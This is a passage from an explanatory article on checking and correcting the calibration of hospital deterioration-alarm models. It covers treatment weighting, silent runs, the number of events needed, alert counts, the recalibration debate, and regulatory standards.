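**Weighting for treatment.** Some patients go untreated without any experiment, because staff are busy or disagree with the alert. Comparing predictions with the outcomes of these patients alone would be misleading, since staff tend to treat the sickest. Weighting tries to correct for this. Suppose half of the example ward's high group has a risk of 10% without treatment and the other half has a risk of 20%, and staff treat a quarter of the first half and three quarters of the second:

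| Risk without treatment | Patient-days | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight | Weighted patient-days | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 150 | 15 | 1.33 | 200 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 10 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
| Both | 400 | 200 | 25 | | 400 | 60 |

The raw frequency among untreated patients is 25 in 200, or 12.5%, which is too low. Each untreated patient is given a weight of 1 divided by their chance of going untreated, so they also represent similar patients who received treatment. The weighted frequency is 60 in 400, or 15%, which is correct.

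The method depends on the records containing every important reason for treatment. If a nurse calls the team because a patient looks gray, and nobody writes that down, the weights will be wrong. The method also requires some untreated patients of every kind. When staff respond to every alert, as on the example ward, there are no untreated patients above the threshold to represent the treated ones.

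The 2025 preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared NEWS with simpler and more complex alternatives for predicting death within 24 hours at fifteen Danish hospitals. The hospitals already used NEWS, so the recorded deaths partly reflected how staff had responded to its scores. To account for this, the study weighted the data using propensity scores, which estimate each patient's chance of treatment, before assessing AUROC, calibration and net benefit.

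The most complex model used boosted trees with vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Its AUROC was 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS, but its net benefit was higher by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, with data on 2,080,765 hospital encounters. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) gives the revised figure as 1.9. It reports an advantage of 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS score of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those scoring 7 or more.

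The high-scoring patients are also the most likely to receive urgent treatment, so the larger figure depends most on the weights. Yesil notes that records can't fully account for undocumented decisions at the bedside. The weighting makes the comparison fairer than using raw outcomes, but it is uncertain how much of the treatment effect it removed.

**Modeling the response.** If a hospital knows how well its response works, it can work backward from the observed frequency:

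risk if ignored = observed frequency / (1 − *r* × *e*)

On the example ward, staff act on every alert (*r* = 1) and halve the risk (*e* = 0.5), so an observed 7.5% becomes 15%. The result depends heavily on *e*. If the hospital used the 16% reduction from the study by Escobar and colleagues, it would get 8.9%, and the high group would still lose its alerts. If it assumed a 70% reduction, it would get 25%.

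A more ambitious version trains the model with the response as an input, then uses it to predict each patient's risk with and without a response. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models, which could also show who would benefit most from a visit. These models require either large randomized trials with detailed patient data or records that contain all the important reasons for treatment, so they are not yet realistic for most hospitals.

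The hospital can more easily get evidence from patients below the alert threshold. On the example ward, events in the low and moderate groups still occur at the predicted rates of 0.5% and 4% after launch. If a new treatment had halved everyone's odds, as in the earlier drift example, these rates would have fallen too. A drop only above the threshold suggests that the alerts are working, while a drop on both sides suggests a wider change that calls for recalibration.

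The test is imperfect. A patient whose risk fell below the threshold after yesterday's visit may still be benefiting from that visit, and staff who spend more time on alerts may have less time for other patients. Missing inputs, which Kopanitsa linked to drift, can also distort high predictions more than low ones. Still, a hospital that finds over-prediction only among patients with alerts should not adjust those predictions until it has evidence from patients whose alerts were withheld.

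## Checking calibration before a model goes live

Before a hospital switches on an alarm, it can test the model on its own patients while staff still work without the predictions. The check goes in this order:

1. Fix the event, the time window and the patients to include.
2. Run the model silently on live data.
3. Draw the calibration curve and look closely at the part around the alert threshold.
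4. Count the alerts that staff would have received.
5. Accept the model, correct it or reject it.
6. Test any correction on new patients.

### Event, window and patients

The hospital should write these choices down before anyone sees a result. An analyst who is free to switch the outcome between death within 24 hours and transfer within 48 can often find a version that makes the model look good. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) advise testing on patients who match those the model will serve, and applying the model exactly as its developers specified it. If the hospital refits the model at this stage, it will be testing a different model.

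The developers of CHARTwatch, a ward alarm at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, left very short and very long stays out of the training data. They kept those stays in the test data so that the results would reflect live use (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022, *From compute to care*).

Timing errors are easy to miss. A nurse may measure a pulse at 8:00 and enter it at 8:40. In a test on old records, the model can seem to have the pulse at 8:00, although on the live ward it would not have it until 8:40. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which describes the machine-learning program at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, suggests using the time of entry. One of the program's projects also had to change the event it predicted, which was originally death or a heart transplant. Every transplant patient had already been on a waiting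 list, so predicting a transplant would have told doctors nothing new. The team switched to predicting death or joining the list.

Setting the pass mark in advance also helps. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends agreeing beforehand on recalibration procedures and on limits outside which the hospital suspends the model. The example ward might decide to launch if the O:E ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, patients with predicted risks near 10% have an event about 10% of the time, and the response team can handle the alerts. Those limits are a judgment, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

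### Running the model silently

Past records are a poor substitute for a silent run, because live data are often later, messier and less complete. In silent runs of 12 models that predict laboratory results, AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One likely reason is that some inputs that seemed to be available in the hospital's database were missing when the models ran. *DEPLOYR*, which reports these results, recommends basing the final decision to launch on data from the silent run.

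CHARTwatch's silent run began in November 2019. The team planned four months, then added six more because of the pandemic. During the run, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, so the team had to rescale the new values before they reached the model. Connections to the databases of medications and nurses' notes were unreliable, so the team dropped both inputs, with no loss of performance. When the hospital moved patients and formed new teams to treat COVID-19, the developers had to change how the software identified the ward's patients.

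*The silent trial* reports a much worse case, in which a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 before its silent run and 0.50 during it. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they dealt with these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two new sets of silent data. Recalibration could not have fixed the failing version, because that version ranked infants no better than chance.

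### How many events the check needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more (*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). On the example ward, where an event follows 2% of patient-days, collecting 200 events would take 10,000 patient-days, or ten months if the ward has 1,000 patient-days a month.

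This table shows the 95% intervals the ward could expect if the model were correct and the patient-days were independent.

| Events | Patient-days | Months | O:E ratio | Calibration slope | Event frequency in the high group (true risk 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.65 to 1.54 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 7% to 29% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.87 to 1.13 | 11% to 21% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 12% to 19% |
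| 376 | 18,800 | 19 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 13% to 18% |

If the ward only wants to know whether the high-risk group's true risk exceeds its 10% threshold, 100 events are just about enough. Estimating a full calibration curve requires more events.

Under the rule of 200, a study can also have too few events. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, in a population where 22% have one. Getting an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 took 302 events for the O:E ratio and 531 events, from 2,430 patients, for the slope. With 200 events, the interval for the slope would run from about 0.84 to 1.17. An interval for the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87 took only 85 events, so a study large enough to measure ranking can be much too small to measure calibration.

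The figure of 531 may not suit every ward. In the simulations, the slope was harder to estimate when predicted risks were close together and, for a given number of events, when the event was common. The example ward has rare events and widely spread risks, so 200 events are enough to estimate its slope precisely, but it needs 376 to estimate the O:E ratio precisely.

Evaluators also choose how precise the estimates should be. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide required 408 events in 949 patients. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 required 918 events but made the calibration curves only slightly more stable.

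Before collecting any data, an analyst can use simulation to check whether the planned sample is large enough. The analyst simulates 100 datasets of that size, assuming that the model is correct, and draws all 100 calibration curves on one plot. For a COVID-19 model, with only 100 patients in each dataset, the event frequencies on these curves ranged from 0 to about 30% where the predicted risk was below 5%. If the curves vary that much, the sample is too small. At a minimum, they should stay close together around the risk thresholds that staff will use.

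### Many predictions from one patient

All these counts assume one prediction per patient-day. With hourly predictions, nine deteriorating patients are enough to produce more than 200 predictions that came true, so the 200 should count patients rather than predictions. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes patients who have an event from sets of observations followed by an event.

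An analyst can pick one prediction at random from each patient-day, or keep them all and resample whole patients to calculate the confidence band. Many researchers instead use only the first set of observations from each stay. In the review by Gerry and colleagues, 55 validation studies used one set per patient, and 41 of those used the first. Using the first set is simple, but it tests the model only around admission, and a ward alarm has to work throughout the stay.

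### What a small hospital can do

A five-bed unit has at most 1,825 patient-days a year. At an event rate of 2%, it would have about 37 events a year and take more than five years to reach 200.

Riley and colleagues suggest combining data from several hospitals. The hospitals can then compare their separate O:E ratios to see whether opposite errors are canceling out in the combined data. A small hospital can score several years of its past records to get more events, then use a short silent run to check the data feed. A month of live predictions contains few events but many inputs, so the hospital can quickly see whether the average predicted risk or the share of missing values differs from the past records.

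A small hospital can also combine its own result with results from other hospitals. Suppose earlier studies found that a model's calibration intercept averages 0 across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hospital measures an intercept of 0.6 from 20 events. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 0.49, which is still close to the local result. If the hospital had only five events, its result would get about half the weight, and the estimate would be 0.31.

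### Counting alerts

The silent run also shows how much work the alarm will create. The measures listed in *Accelerating health system innovation*, from Duke's health innovation institute, include alerts per shift and the time staff need to evaluate each one. The alert count has to account for rules that silence repeat alerts. CHARTwatch, for example, does not send a second alert about the same patient within 48 hours.

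Yan and colleagues show clinicians the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at several thresholds. In their hypothetical example, a threshold of 19.2% gives 494 alerts in ten months, 154 of them true, and a threshold of 18.2% gives 520, of which 162 are true. These figures also allow a rough calibration check. Lowering the threshold adds 26 alerts for patients with predicted risks between 18.2% and 19.2%, and 8 of these patients (31%) had the event. The model may therefore under-predict risk in this range, though with so few patients the true figure could be from 17% to 50%.

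CHARTwatch's clinicians wanted about two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a threshold that gave a positive predictive value of 40% in the validation data. The value fell to 31% in the silent run, or 2.3 false alerts for each true one, and to 27% after launch. Staff responding to alerts might explain the drop after launch, but not the earlier one, because they saw no alerts during the silent run.

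If the hospital corrects the model, it must count the alerts again. On the example ward, a model that predicts odds three times too low would produce 10 alerts a month during the silent run. After the correction it would produce 50, and a response team that had agreed to 10 might not be able to cope.

### Accept, correct or reject

A model can miss the usual calibration targets and still be good enough for the decisions it informs. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its calibration slope was 0.72, which would fall short of most targets. But predicted risk matched observed frequency up to about 15%, and the model over-predicted only above 20%. Doctors are likely to make decisions at risks of 5% to 10%, and they would probably treat a patient at 30% risk the same way as one at 50%. A hospital could accept this model for those decisions,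 provided nobody quotes its highest predicted risks to patients.

Correcting a model makes sense when it ranks patients well by risk and its calibration curve is off in a simple way, such as lying wholly above the diagonal. Rejecting it is right when it no longer separates high-risk from low-risk patients, or when the corrected model would produce too many alerts for staff to handle or too few to be worth the trouble.

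The hospital should test a correction on patients whose data were not used to fit it. The example ward could use the first five months of its silent run, with about 100 events, to fit a new intercept, and the next five to test it. The test has to finish before alerts reach staff, because the alerts may then change the outcomes. But each extra month of testing delays any benefit from the alerts.

### Correcting an error nobody can explain

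Experts disagree about what to do when a model fails the calibration check for unknown reasons. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues advised that a hospital should consider updating the model to make predictions more accurate for its new patients. In 2023, Youssef and colleagues argued that recurring local validation, in which each hospital keeps testing the model on its own patients, should replace external validation.

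In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to correcting a model before looking for the cause of its miscalibration. They accept that miscalibration does harm, and one of them, Andrew Vickers, worked with Van Calster on the simulations of harmful models described earlier.

In their example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B tests the model, finds that it is miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The cause is a difference in how pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumors. There are five possibilities:

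| Situation | Better model | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| B's pathology is unusual | The original, in most hospitals | Harmful if other hospitals adopt it |
| A's pathology is unusual | The corrected one, in most hospitals | Helpful |
| Both approaches are common | Depends on the hospital's approach | Worse predictions at hospitals that work like A |
| Three approaches are common | A separate version for each | Suits only hospitals that work like B |
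| B is about to adopt A's approach | The original, even at B | Harmful at B after the change |

Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that reflexive correction would likely do harm when B's pathology is unusual or when B is about to change. But if B uses the corrected model only on its own patients, the correction helps them in every case except when B is about to change. A hospital setting up a ward alarm usually doesn't plan to export its model, so most of the table's warnings apply to researchers who publish corrected models for others.

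Hospitals should worry more about the last row. Suppose a software fault makes the example ward's predicted odds three times too low during the silent run, and the hospital triples them to compensate. When an engineer repairs the fault a month later, the odds become three times too high, which on this ward is worse than having no alarm. CHARTwatch's team faced a similar risk when the troponin test changed, but it knew the cause, so it could adjust the input instead of the predictions.

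Knowing the cause can also help other hospitals, even if they don't collect any data. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a study in which a family history of prostate cancer had a stronger effect in ordinary clinics than in research data. This was because researchers had recorded every affected relative, including old men with harmless tumors, while doctors noted only the striking cases.

Some critics object to local validation mainly because of its cost. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and running 5,000 separate studies of one sepsis model would be too slow and expensive. They also question what "local" means, since patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

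This is a good argument against 5,000 research studies, but a hospital needs something much smaller. It must feed live data into the model anyway to run an alarm, and comparing the predictions with later events takes little extra work. The shortage of events is a harder problem, and looking for causes doesn't avoid it. Swaminathan and colleagues concede that this search takes expertise and high-quality data, which small hospitals are the least likely to have.

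The best reply to them is that an error still misleads patients while researchers look for its cause. Their own example is a heart-attack model with predicted risks 20 times too low, so that a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. Van Calster and colleagues mention couples who get false hope from a model that exaggerates their chance of having a baby through IVF.

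During a silent run nobody relies on the predictions, so the hospital can spend a few weeks looking for the cause of poor calibration, such as missing inputs, changed units or a mismatched event definition. If it finds no cause, it seems right to correct the model anyway, record that the cause is unknown and check again within months. If the model is already live, the hospital should correct or pause it while investigating, unless the error is over-prediction that the alerts may have caused.

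Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has considered the cause, and they think even a partial explanation is useful, so the two sides differ little in practice. Youssef and colleagues are right that one test is not enough, because calibration drifts. But local tests can't fully replace external ones, since a small hospital depends on results from elsewhere.

Hospitals that want to test repeatedly have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use.

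### How often anyone checks

Studies published up to June 2019 seldom checked the calibration of early-warning scores. Gerry and colleagues reviewed studies from this period, including 84 that tested a score on new data. According to the abstract, 69 of these measured discrimination and only 13 assessed calibration. In the main text, the number that assessed calibration is 15, of which 11 used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test and 4 showed a calibration plot. None of the studies in the review measured net benefit. Many were small, and a quarter of the validations had fewer than 35 patients with an event.

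This is partly excusable because the scores that researchers tested most often, NEWS and the older modified early-warning score, are points systems that don't give a probability to calibrate. The review also predates many of the machine-learning alarms now in use.

More recent evidence is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after the development stage. Few of them covered live use, and they were skewed towards radiology. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

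Even hospitals that do a silent run may not report calibration. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions that measured accuracy, precision, sensitivity and the F1 score, which combines the last two. Pou-Prom and colleagues measured CHARTwatch by its AUROC, positive predictive value and sensitivity. Other hospitals may check calibration without publishing the results, so nobody knows how many alarms have gone live without this check.

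### What standards and laws ask

Research standards are the most explicit about calibration. Under TRIPOD, a 2015 reporting guideline, authors who test a model should report calibration both as a plot and in numbers, as Riley and colleagues explain. TRIPOD+AI, which replaced it in 2024, recommends that they specify how they measured performance, such as calibration, and describe any recalibration. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of such studies, includes calibration in a proper evaluation. These documents apply to researchers and reviewers. They don't require hospitals to test anything, and they don't define how much miscalibration is acceptable.

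In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine-learning practice. The principles include testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after launch, but no standard for calibration. Pou-Prom and colleagues followed all ten with CHARTwatch. They also considered a silent run crucial and noted that the principles did not include one.

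Regulatory authorization does not show that a device works at a particular hospital. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only 3 of 1,357 authorized AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need outside certification, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their makers must declare the accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The act does not name calibration as one of those measures, so a company could declare only an AUROC and leave the hospital to find out whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event.
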